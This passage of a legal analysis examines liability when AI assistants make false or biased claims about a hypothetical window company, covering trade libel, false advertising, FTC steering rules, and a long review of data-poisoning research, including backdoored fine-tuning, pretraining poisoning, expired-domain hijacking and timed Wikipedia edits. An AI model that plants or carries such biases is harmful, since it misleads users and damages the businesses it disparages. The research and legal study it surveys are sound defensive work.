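The objection is strong because Bailey demanded an explanation for one unfavourable ranking of one politician. It would be weaker against a narrower inquiry. If a company advertised that its assistant never took political sides while instructing its human raters to mark down favourable answers about Republicans, the state could challenge the advertisement. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and proving the advertisement misleading wouldn't require a court to decide where Trump belongs in the ranking.

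No lawsuit over the rankings appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta* lists no further step after July 9, 2025, and Bailey left office that September for a job at the FBI. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Platformer that the legal rule may not matter if companies find it easier to appease officials than to resist them. A company could retrain its model to rank Trump higher, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. There is no public evidence that any of the four did so.

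### Trade libel, for false claims about a product

A company has options besides a defamation claim when an assistant makes a false claim about its products without attacking its honesty. If an assistant falsely says that Pellworth's windows fail Ohio's energy code, the statement may not defame Pellworth, because a firm can sell a poor window in good faith. But it could be injurious falsehood, which lawyers call trade libel when it concerns the quality of goods or services.

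Under section 623A of the Restatement (Second), Pellworth would have to prove that the statement was false and that the developer acted with what amounts to actual malice. The developer must also have intended to cause financial harm or had reason to recognise that it was likely. Pellworth would also have to prove that it lost money, since courts do not presume harm here. As with Wolf River, cancelled orders would be better evidence than a general fall in sales.

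These requirements make trade libel harder to win than a private company's defamation claim, which usually needs only negligence. *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union* (1984) illustrates the difficulty. A magazine reviewer wrote that the sound of instruments played through Bose's loudspeakers tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and that the reviewer knew this. The Supreme Court still ruled for the magazine, because an inaccurate description of what the reviewer had heard did not prove actual malice.

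Pellworth would again need a letter to put the right people at the developer on notice, and the letter would have to identify a false statement. Calling the windows ugly is an opinion, so it is not trade libel even if Pellworth has sent a letter objecting to it.

### When an assistant runs down its maker's competitors

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also prohibits false advertising. Section 43(a)(1)(B) covers false or misleading statements of fact made in "commercial advertising or promotion" about the nature or quality of anyone's goods, services or commercial activities. One large advantage over trade libel is that the plaintiff need not prove the advertiser knew the claim was false or was careless about its truth. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have lost sales or reputation because of the misrepresentation but need not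 be a direct competitor.

Most AI answers about Pellworth would fall outside the Act because the developer neither sells nor advertises windows. The Act could apply, however, if a home improvement chain that installs windows put an assistant on its website, and the assistant falsely told shoppers that Pellworth's windows fail the energy code and then recommended the chain's own. Those statements would serve much the same purpose as a sales pitch or a brochure. The likely defendant would be the chain, as the deployer, even if another company trained the model.

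General assistants are harder to classify. Google sells phones, and OpenAI sells subscriptions that compete with Anthropic's. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT which assistant is best for private documents, and it falsely answers that Anthropic publishes its customers' files. Many courts ask whether a statement is commercial speech, is meant to persuade people to buy the defendant's product, and reached enough of the relevant customers. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT answers questions on every subject and that a reply to one user is not an advertisement.

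A trained-in bias would weaken the argument about a single reply. If the same falsehood appeared in 70 of every 100 answers to a common question, it could reach more customers than a magazine advertisement. It would still be difficult to prove that the answers were meant to promote a product. They would look like promotion if OpenAI had trained the model to steer people away from Anthropic, but not if the falsehood came from skewed web pages, because nobody would have chosen it to sell anything. So although the Act does not require fault, a plaintiff might have to find out why the model was biased.

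An older dispute over a ranking suggests how courts might treat chatbots' rankings. In *Gordon & Breach v. American Institute of Physics* (1994), two physics societies had published surveys that rated their own journals as more cost-effective than a commercial publisher's. A federal judge held that the original articles were not advertising, but that the societies' later use of the results to promote their journals to librarians could be. The societies eventually won because the publisher failed to prove their claims false. By analogy, an assistant's answer to a neutral question might fall outside the Act, but a developer that used the answer in a sales campaign would risk liability.

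The statement must be one of fact, whatever the setting. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2023), a security program labelled a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat". The Ninth Circuit held that these labels were more like fact than opinion when they came from a security company, and could support a Lanham Act claim if the plaintiff proved the other elements. An assistant that simply ranks its maker's product first is probably engaging in ordinary sales talk. No court appears to have decided whether an assistant's attack on a competitor, prompted or not, counts as commercial advertising.

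### Neutrality rules for AI that the government buys

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after Missouri's letters, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means that models answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

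In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts and obtain basic documentation about the model, along with a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The order allows exceptions for national security systems. A developer can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing material such as the model's standing instructions or test results, and does not necessarily have to hand over the model's parameters.

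These rules bind agencies directly and developers only through their contracts, so a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore them. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two advocacy groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, criticizes the order for singling out ideas such as critical race theory and systemic racism as objectionable. The groups nonetheless accept that the order may be lawful for models the government buys, because a government can generally choose which speech to adopt as its own.

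If a federal employee's assistant disparaged Pellworth, the employee could report it, and the agency could demand a correction or end the contract. Pellworth itself could not do either, because the order states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, and Pellworth is not a party to the developer's contract. The neutrality principle is about ideology, so it would not obviously cover bias against a window company.

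### The FTC's proposal and later state lawsuits

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, proposed applying a theory like Missouri's to AI sold to the public. The previous December, Trump had ordered it to issue a policy statement. The FTC (2026) argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's output to serve undisclosed ideological objectives, which would violate Section 5 of the FTC Act. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* notes that the Commission also lists profit as a possible motive. The theory might therefore cover a developer that secretly trained its assistant to promote its own products.

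The proposal is about steering, so it would fit poorly with a hallucination or an accidental bias from skewed data. According to *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, a policy statement is the FTC's least binding tool, and all but one of the examples in this one are hypothetical. The real example involved misleading claims that an AI tool could replace customer service staff. The FTC would also let companies avoid the problem with clear disclaimers. Disclaimers might keep consumers from being misled about a model's leanings, but Pellworth would still lose customers if a model were openly biased against it.

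Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation say the proposal violates the First Amendment. They argue that every developer has to choose which answers to reward during fine-tuning, so there is no neutral, unaltered model that the FTC could tell a company to restore. They add that a future Commission could use the same power against answers it disliked about climate science or vaccines. Under their argument, the FTC could still act on specific false marketing claims. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final statement. Even if it does, only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a disparaged company could not sue under it.

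Montana's attorney general raised consumer-protection law with Google over Gemini in a February 2024 letter (Montana Attorney General, 2024). On October 14, 2026, eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under their own deception laws. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the suits as resting on the claim that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They concern safety rather than political rankings, and they start from the kind of public marketing claims that Bailey's letter to Microsoft never quoted. If a developer advertised its assistant as impartial between local businesses, and its own tests showed the model steering homeowners away from Pellworth, a state could bring a similar case. Pellworth could supply evidence, but any penalties or refunds would normally go to the state or to the assistant's customers.

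## Poisoning experiments and the liability of the poisoner

A competitor that poisoned training data with false stories about Pellworth Windows would have little defence on fault, because it made the stories up. Pellworth would have more trouble identifying the competitor and proving that the planted text caused the assistant's answers.

### Early experiments with planted text

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) altered the training data of Alpaca, a small assistant that other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama model on 52,000 questions and answers. They replaced some of these examples with ones whose answers were subtly negative about Joe Biden. With 26 planted examples, the share of negative answers to new questions about Biden rose from 0% to 26%, and with 52 it rose to 40%. The model answered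 general questions about as well as before, so an ordinary quality test would not have caught the change.

Planting 520 examples raised the share of negative answers about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, but raised the share about abortion only from 10% to 32%. The researchers suspect that the examples had less effect on abortion because Llama's pretraining text contained far more about it than about OpenAI. If they are right, it would be easier to bias a model against a regional window company than against a president.

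Outsiders rarely control fine-tuning data, though, because developers tend to write it themselves or get it from contractors and public datasets. Pretraining text comes largely from the open web, where outsiders can publish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They planted text in 0.1% of this data, some of it favouring one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson's, and some asserting falsehoods, such as California being larger than Texas. They then fine-tuned the models into assistants on clean data, but the models still leaned towards the planted product or falsehood when asked new questions.

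This was the early experiment closest to a trained-in bias about a company. But the poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, which is 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand novels. A commercial training set may be a hundred times larger. The team tested smaller amounts only with an attack that made the model produce gibberish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a poisoning attack's success may depend on the number of planted documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the largest more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. About 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training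 tokens.

This does not mean that 250 web pages would ruin Pellworth's reputation. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, not to disparage anyone. Nothing else in the training data conflicts with a meaningless phrase followed by nonsense, whereas an accusation against a company has to outweigh whatever else the model has learned about it. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effect would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a commercial assistant.

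### Planted opinions in 2026

Newer experiments come closer to disparagement. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of the falsehoods with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but only 32% with 500.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether comments left on other people's websites would reach a training set. They simulated the process without posting anything on real sites. Among 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, 3.4% had comment sections. After text extraction and quality filtering, about 0.13% of all pages could have carried a planted comment into the training data. At that rate, getting 250 comments through would take roughly 190,000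 attempts, which is a lot for a rival window company but not for a professional spammer.

The team then trained small models on text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. Before fine-tuning, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, showed the planted preference in 71.5% of tests, against 52.5% for an unpoisoned model. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this preference, bringing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%.

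This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that planted preferences outlasted fine-tuning. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and different planted text, and either difference could explain the conflict. Both teams planted preferences between well-known companies. Such a preference is milder than an accusation of fraud, and it has to compete with a great deal of existing text about those companies.

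Hostility to a named person can last when the poisoner has better access. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned negativity towards Elon Musk into six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative, compared with 3% or less of the answers to questions that did not concern him. This comparison doesn't show how often an untouched model would criticise Musk. In most of the poisoned models, planted examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment is better evidence of what a contractor or employee could do than of what a competitor with a website could do.

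Text can poison a model even if its writer did not intend to influence one. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu then asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

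The model often repeated the story without the false number. In a further test, the misleading wording led the model to claim there had been arrests even when the training text gave the figure of 24. A developer that checked training text only for wrong numbers would have missed the problem.

### Finding and removing a planted bias

Hughes and colleagues could often find a trigger phrase by trying thousands of candidates and seeing which ones changed the model's behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This method doesn't work for hostility to a named person or company, because the name is the only trigger and the tester must already suspect that the model is biased against it. Pellworth would know which name to try, but a developer could hardly test every window company in Ohio.

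A planted bias is hard to remove. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of certain components from models with a planted negative tone, the share of negative answers fell from 46% to about 26%, but scores on a general knowledge test also fell, from 58% to about 44%. Deleting 90% reduced the test scores to chance and left the models more negative than before.

Researchers have also tried "unlearning", or training a model further to cancel the influence of chosen examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports success with models that summarise text, after the researchers traced the planted examples in fine-tuning sets of 5,000 to 30,000 items, which are vastly smaller than pretraining datasets. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", cites tests in which existing methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning even though the testers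 knew exactly which examples were poisoned.

A problem can also remain after a model's answers are corrected. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then retrained them on the truth. The models gave the right capitals again, but decisions that relied on that knowledge did not fully recover. Similarly, an assistant might stop calling Pellworth a cheat but still leave it off every list of recommended installers.

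### What remains unshown for commercial models

Pellworth would have to prove that an outsider posted a false accusation on the web, that a commercial developer's filters let it through, that the model learned it, and that it survived fine-tuning and reached customers. No published experiment appears to have shown the whole sequence. The largest model that any of these teams trained from scratch on poisoned text had 13 billion parameters, and it learned to produce gibberish rather than a false accusation. Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned text got through one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

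Yan and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a commercial product. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant the bias against Biden in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 29% of its answers about him were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean version. Adding an instruction to avoid bias reduced this only to 12%. The researchers supplied the fine-tuning examples themselves, so their result should mainly worry deployers that fine-tune a commercial model on someone else's data.

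### The trade in planted answers

People try to influence commercial assistants, mostly to sell things. In China, this business is called generative engine optimisation, or GEO. The Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes a March 2026 exposé of firms that flooded the web with invented product tests and fake experts. An AI product had recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. The newspaper found that by June the business had carried on under more respectable names such as "source management".

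Sellers question the assistant before and after they place their material, and they consider the service delivered when the client appears in the answer. This suggests much of the trade works through web search at answer time, since developers do not retrain models on a client's schedule. Such manipulation does not itself create a trained-in bias.

In October 2026, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small generative engine optimization (GEO) provider 50,000 yuan, about $7,000, for inventing rankings in bulk (IT Home, *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款*, 2026). The case concerned false promotion, but a provider could use the same method to disparage a client's competitor.

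A Chinese regulator has less to prove than Pellworth would. Chen and Zhu, two competition-law scholars, write in their commentary *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026) that false commercial promotion can be unlawful even if no AI repeats it and no consumer believes it. Pellworth wants compensation, so it must show that the planted text influenced an AI's answer and that the answer led to a lost order.

Google's spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). Google can remove a page from its results, but that doesn't compensate anyone. Some poisoners have no client and target the models themselves. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility to AI, cites one such project, Poison Fountain, which encourages website owners to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers.

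No court appears to have held anyone liable for poisoning a language model against a person or company, so Pellworth would have to rely on older rules.

### Responsibility for words that the model chose

Under section 576 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who starts a libel is liable for the harm caused by its repetition if they intended or authorised the repetition, if it was reasonably to be expected, or if the repeater was privileged to pass the statement on. In Virginia, the test is whether the repetition was the "natural and probable consequence" of the original, according to Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Effect of Foreseeable Republication on Liability of Original Defamer*.

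A poisoner fits this rule better than most originators do. Someone who gossips at a party may be surprised to see the story in a newspaper, but a competitor who plants text for a model to learn from wants the model to repeat it. The competitor must still have caused the repetition. In *Curley v. Vick*, a California court declined to hold the people behind a letter liable for an airline's republication of it because they had not proximately caused it. A poisoner could likewise argue that the model would have made the accusation without the planted text.

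New York is less generous to plaintiffs. *Ronald Geraci v. Thomas Probst* restates its rule that the originator is not responsible for unauthorised repetition "by others over whom he has no control", because each repeater answers for the harm they cause. This works badly for an AI answer. If the developer was not at fault, neither it nor the poisoner would be liable for the repetition, even though the poisoner intended it. Pellworth could reply that planting text for a model to learn amounts to requesting the repetition, or that the competitor itself published the statement, using the model as a tool.

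Different wording should rarely relieve the poisoner of liability. If the planted pages say that Pellworth takes deposits and disappears, and the assistant says that it "collects money for work it never does", the accusation is the same. The bushfire experiment suggests that training removes the details of such claims but preserves the story. A new detail is a harder case. If the model adds that Pellworth's owner went to prison, the competitor could say that it never planted that claim. A court would have to decide whether the invention was foreseeable, and the competitor could not plausibly deny knowing that models embellish.

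The filing deadline could be a bigger obstacle. Ohio gives libel plaintiffs only one year to sue, and for text on a public website the year usually starts when the text first appears. If the competitor posted its stories in March 2024 and the developer released a model trained on them in June 2025, a claim over the original posts would have expired before any homeowner saw the model's answer. Pellworth would then have to persuade a court that each AI answer was a new publication for which the competitor was responsible.

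### Planted text that only changes the tone

The competitor might avoid false statements and instead publish two hundred gloomy but accurate accounts of Pellworth's two late jobs, so that the assistant comes to describe the firm as a risky choice. Pellworth has little recourse under defamation law against true accounts, however many the competitor posts.

The model might turn those accurate accounts into a false accusation. The California Courts of Appeal (1975) considered a similar distortion by a human editor in *Montandon v. Triangle Publications*. A television station had sent TV Guide a notice about a programme on "party girls" and prostitution, and the magazine shortened it in a way that made the guest, a writer, look like a call girl. The court rejected the argument that the magazine was the station's agent merely because the station knew an editor might change its text. A competitor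 that had planted only true accounts could similarly argue that it wasn't responsible for the accusation merely because it knew the model might change them. That argument would be much less convincing if the competitor's emails showed that it had adjusted the wording until a test model accused Pellworth of fraud.

A poisoner would probably find it hard to stay truthful. Two hundred accounts of two late jobs would need two hundred authors, most of them pretending to be customers. "I hired Pellworth and regretted it" is false if the writer never hired Pellworth. A poisoner who competes with Pellworth might then also face a false advertising claim under the Lanham Act, if a court accepted that posts written for a model to read count as commercial promotion.

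Chen and Zhu argue that selecting and endlessly repeating true information can also be poisoning if it systematically misleads consumers. That would cover the competitor's campaign, but such repetition is hard to distinguish from ordinary advertising, in which companies repeat their strengths and leave out their weaknesses. Chen and Zhu concede that publishing accurate information many times is not unlawful in itself.

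### Computer misuse and interference with business

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly targets people who enter computers without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether a person was entitled to access the information, regardless of their purpose. Anyone may post on an open forum, and the developer's crawler copies the post afterwards, so someone who poisons a model this way has not broken into a computer. Someone who used a stolen password to alter a training dataset clearly would have.

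The Act also covers people who knowingly transmit information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of a program or data, so a prosecutor could argue that planted text impairs a model's integrity. The poisoner would answer that the model did what its developer built it to do, which was to learn from text the developer chose to collect. Chen and Zhu see a similar difficulty in Chinese law, because an AI system can quote false information without any disruption to its operation.

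Even if the prosecutor's argument succeeded, it would help the developer more than Pellworth. The Act lets victims sue, but it mainly compensates for technical harm, such as the cost of investigating and repairing a system, and lost window orders do not fit that category well.

A claim for interference with business relations suits Pellworth better. Pellworth would generally have to show that the competitor deliberately drove away likely customers by improper means, such as lying to them. Telling customers the truth normally doesn't count as improper, so the claim probably fails if the planted text is true and adds little to defamation if it is false. The claim probably wouldn't avoid the one-year deadline for defamation either. Ohio allows longer for interference claims, but courts tend to apply the shorter limit when a claim is really about a defamatory statement.

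### Finding the poisoner and proving cause

Pellworth can sue an unknown defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court to order websites to reveal who posted the text. Courts protect anonymous speakers, so Pellworth must first show that its case has substance. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) that a plaintiff needs enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, except on facts that only the speaker could supply. Pellworth could show that the stories were false, but a website may have kept no useful logs, or the logs may lead to a rented server abroad.

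Pellworth also needs to know which pages to ask about, and only the developer knows what it trained on. A distinctive mistake can help identify them. If the planted stories mention an invented customer, "Mrs Dunleavy of Toledo", and the assistant mentions her too, its answer very probably came from those stories or copies of them.

If the competitor hired a GEO firm, that firm may have the best evidence, because its tests before and after the campaign would show both what the client wanted and what changed. Chen and Zhu would hold the client mainly responsible if it ordered the falsehoods or knowingly allowed them, but would also hold the firm liable for its own part. They want both the client and the firm to keep records of what they placed, where and when.

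Even with a confession, Pellworth would have to show that the planted text caused the accusations. Suppose that 5% of the assistant's answers about Pellworth accused it of fraud without the planted text, and 40% did with it. If the text never prevented an accusation, it caused 35 of every 40, or about 88%. A homeowner who read an accusation therefore probably did so because of the poisoner, and civil courts usually require proof only that something is more likely than not.

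Planted preferences are much harder to trace in this way. If the test scores from Graf and colleagues were shares of real answers, the planted text would account for only about 5% of the answers that favoured the planted company after fine-tuning (2.6 of every 54), and about 27% of those before it. An assistant that has to choose between Boeing and Airbus will often choose Boeing without the planted text, but it is unlikely to accuse an honest window company of fraud without it.

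Pellworth would also need to know the rate without the planted text, because the model may already have been biased. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, before any poisoning, a Llama-2 chat model assigned a higher likelihood to the researchers' negative training text than to their positive text. The most direct test is to train the model twice, with and without the suspect pages, as the experimenters did. A developer might do this for a small fine-tuning set, but repeating the pretraining of a commercial model would cost far more than Pellworth lost. An expert would probably have to compare older and newer versions of the model instead, and rule out other changes between them.

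### When the developer shares the fault

The poisoner's liability does not automatically clear the developer. If Section 230 does not protect the answer, Pellworth can still sue the developer for negligence, because having repeated someone else's libel is not in itself a defence.

The developer will argue that the competitor's deliberate wrongdoing caused the loss, not the developer's own carelessness. Courts often accept this argument when nobody could have foreseen the wrongdoing. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), however, it fails if the danger of such wrongdoing is what made the defendant's conduct careless, as when a hotel leaves its master keys on an unattended desk and then tries to put all the blame on the burglar who used them.

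Large developers can foresee poisoning, because researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind worked with Zhang on the 2024 experiment and researchers from Anthropic worked with Souly on the 2025 experiment. But under the reasoning in *Walters*, foreseeability alone is not negligence, and Pellworth would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would probably have stopped this particular text.

Pellworth's letter would again make fault easier to prove, and the developer could block the story without finding out who planted it.

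### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose Pellworth proves that it lost $1 million in profit. The jury finds the competitor 80% at fault for planting the story and the developer 20% at fault for carelessly letting it through. The competitor has disappeared.

Under joint and several liability, Pellworth can collect the whole loss from either defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the other, which lawyers call contribution. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share.

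| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Pellworth bears | Nothing | $800,000 |
| The developer's claim against the poisoner | $800,000, worthless for now | None |
| If the poisoner later turns up with $300,000 | The developer recovers it and is left paying $700,000 | Pellworth collects it and is left $500,000 short |

Without joint and several liability, Pellworth would bear most of the loss despite having done nothing wrong, though the rule looks harsh on a developer that was only 20% at fault. Several liability also has an odd effect in poisoning cases, because the more blame the jury assigns to the poisoner, the less a careless developer pays. The Restatement (Third) of Torts addresses this by making a defendant that negligently failed to guard against a specific deliberate wrong also liable for the wrongdoer's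 share. That rule seems fairer where the developer ignored a known and preventable danger, but not every state follows it.

In Ohio, a defendant with half the fault or less generally pays only its own share of economic losses, so the developer would probably pay $200,000. The jury may assign fault to someone Pellworth has not sued, but the developer has to raise and prove that person's share. To reduce what it owes, the developer would need evidence that a poisoner existed and influenced the model. That evidence would have to come largely from the developer's own training data, and it could give Pellworth the proof of cause it was missing.

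If Pellworth found the competitor and collected the full $1 million from it, the competitor probably could not recover $200,000 from the developer, because many states refuse contribution to people who cause harm intentionally.

Notice could also change how fault is divided. Suppose $600,000 of the loss came before Pellworth's letter and $400,000 came after it, while the developer did nothing. The jury might set the developer's share at 20% for the first period and 60% for the second. With several liability throughout, the developer would owe $120,000 plus $240,000, or $360,000. But Ohio law makes a defendant with more than half the fault liable for the whole economic loss, so if the court treated the two periods as separate injuries, the developer would owe $120,000 plus the full $400,000, or $520,000.

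## LAION-5B and the liability of those who host training data

If the competitor has disappeared and the developer pays only a fifth of the loss, Pellworth will look for someone else to sue. The developer may have got the false stories from a dataset host, which seldom writes the text it distributes and hardly ever reads it. No court appears to have decided a defamation claim against a host over training data. The best-documented example of a host responding to a complaint concerns a much graver problem, links to child abuse images in a dataset called LAION-5B.

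### What the hosts do

Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit founded in 2007, copies public web pages and makes the archive available for free. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reports that the archive exceeds 9.5 petabytes and supplied over 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's training data. Common Crawl leaves most of the cleaning to developers, who either remove spam, duplicates and hate speech themselves or use one of a few popular versions that someone else has filtered.

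LAION, a German non-profit, builds lists from that archive. LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image and its caption from the web. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION stresses that it distributes only links to images, but it also copies the captions into its files. If a web page had captioned a photograph of Pellworth's owner "convicted fraudster", LAION would be distributing those words itself.

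Hugging Face runs a website where users upload models and datasets for others to download. A spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) that staff cannot see a dataset before a user uploads it. The company scans material afterwards and relies partly on users to report problems. Since Hugging Face also hosted LAION-5B, the caption about Pellworth's owner could have passed through all three organisations before a developer trained a model on it.

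### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The researchers mainly used software that computes a short code, called a hash, from each image and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. They did not view the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

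LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the report from the press one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, but LAION had earlier warnings. In 2021 its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that LAION had tried to remove such material but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it.

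LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. It had removed 2,236 links after comparing its entries with about 16 million hashes from British and Canadian child protection organisations, along with others from Thiel, so nobody at LAION had to open the links. It removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, which kept people from identifying those links by comparing the old list with the new one.

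LAION could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. It urged users to delete or clean them, and said they could do so by comparing their copies with the new list. Neither step changed the models that developers had already trained.

### Why false accusations are harder to remove

A hash can identify a known abuse image because the image itself is illegal. The sentence "Pellworth took my deposit and vanished" is lawful if it is true, and a host can't tell whether it is from the words alone. No organisation keeps a list of known libels, and such a list would miss new wordings anyway. A host could search for Pellworth's name but would then have to separate the false stories from the honest reviews.

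Another complaint from 2024 is a closer comparison. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed the problem for only some, but removed all the links it found in the dataset. The dataset lost little, since it had 5.5 billion entries. But if hosts treated every defamation complaint that way, a builder who really did keep people's deposits could send the same letter as Pellworth and have accurate warnings deleted.

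Other parts of LAION's response would work for text. A host can have someone read complaints within days, and it can tell developers which entries it has withdrawn so they can delete their copies.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that exploit the way hosts collect and release data, so a poisoner does not always need to get false material past the host.

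The first works on lists of links. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The buyer can put a new picture at an address the dataset already lists, and later downloaders will receive it with the old caption. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list.

The researchers bought several lapsed domains and recorded the requests that arrived, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

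The buyer cannot change LAION's captions, so this is a clumsy way to defame a window company. A list of links to articles would be more dangerous because the buyer could rewrite the articles.

The second attack uses Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a complete copy, or snapshot, instead of crawling the live site. When the researchers studied it, Wikipedia made snapshots of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order, so they could usually work out to within about half an hour when it would copy a particular article. A poisoner could add a false sentence just beforehand, and it would remain in that snapshot permanently even if an editor deleted it from the site an hour later.

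Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without editing anything themselves, that a poisoner could have got changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles at no financial cost. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on thousands of articles, but someone who wants to defame one politician may need to change only that politician's article.

### Cheap checks, and who has adopted them

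To prevent the first attack, Carlini and colleagues proposed that hosts publish a hash of each image as they first found it. The developer's download software would discard any image that no longer matched its hash. This method requires few resources, but it rejects images with harmless changes, such as photographs a website has resized. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

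"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" suggested that Wikipedia copy articles into its snapshots in random order over 24 hours, which the paper estimated would protect about 90% of them from a short-lived edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for about a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it.

Six datasets, including four from LAION, now come with image hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool. LAION later used its hashes to find the abuse images. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, though the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

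Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors and no trusted version of each page to compare against. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust content only when it appears on many websites. For defamation this could backfire, since an angry customer's accusation would pass the test if forty websites had copied it. Hashes would also miss a lie that was on the page when the host collected it, because they only show whether the page has changed since then.

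### Is handing over a dataset publication?

Suppose Common Crawl's archive contains the false stories about Pellworth and a developer downloads it. Publication requires a recipient, and in Delaware the recipient must also understand the statement as defamatory. The developer's software processes billions of pages that none of its employees will open, so it is doubtful that the download counts as publishing every sentence in them.

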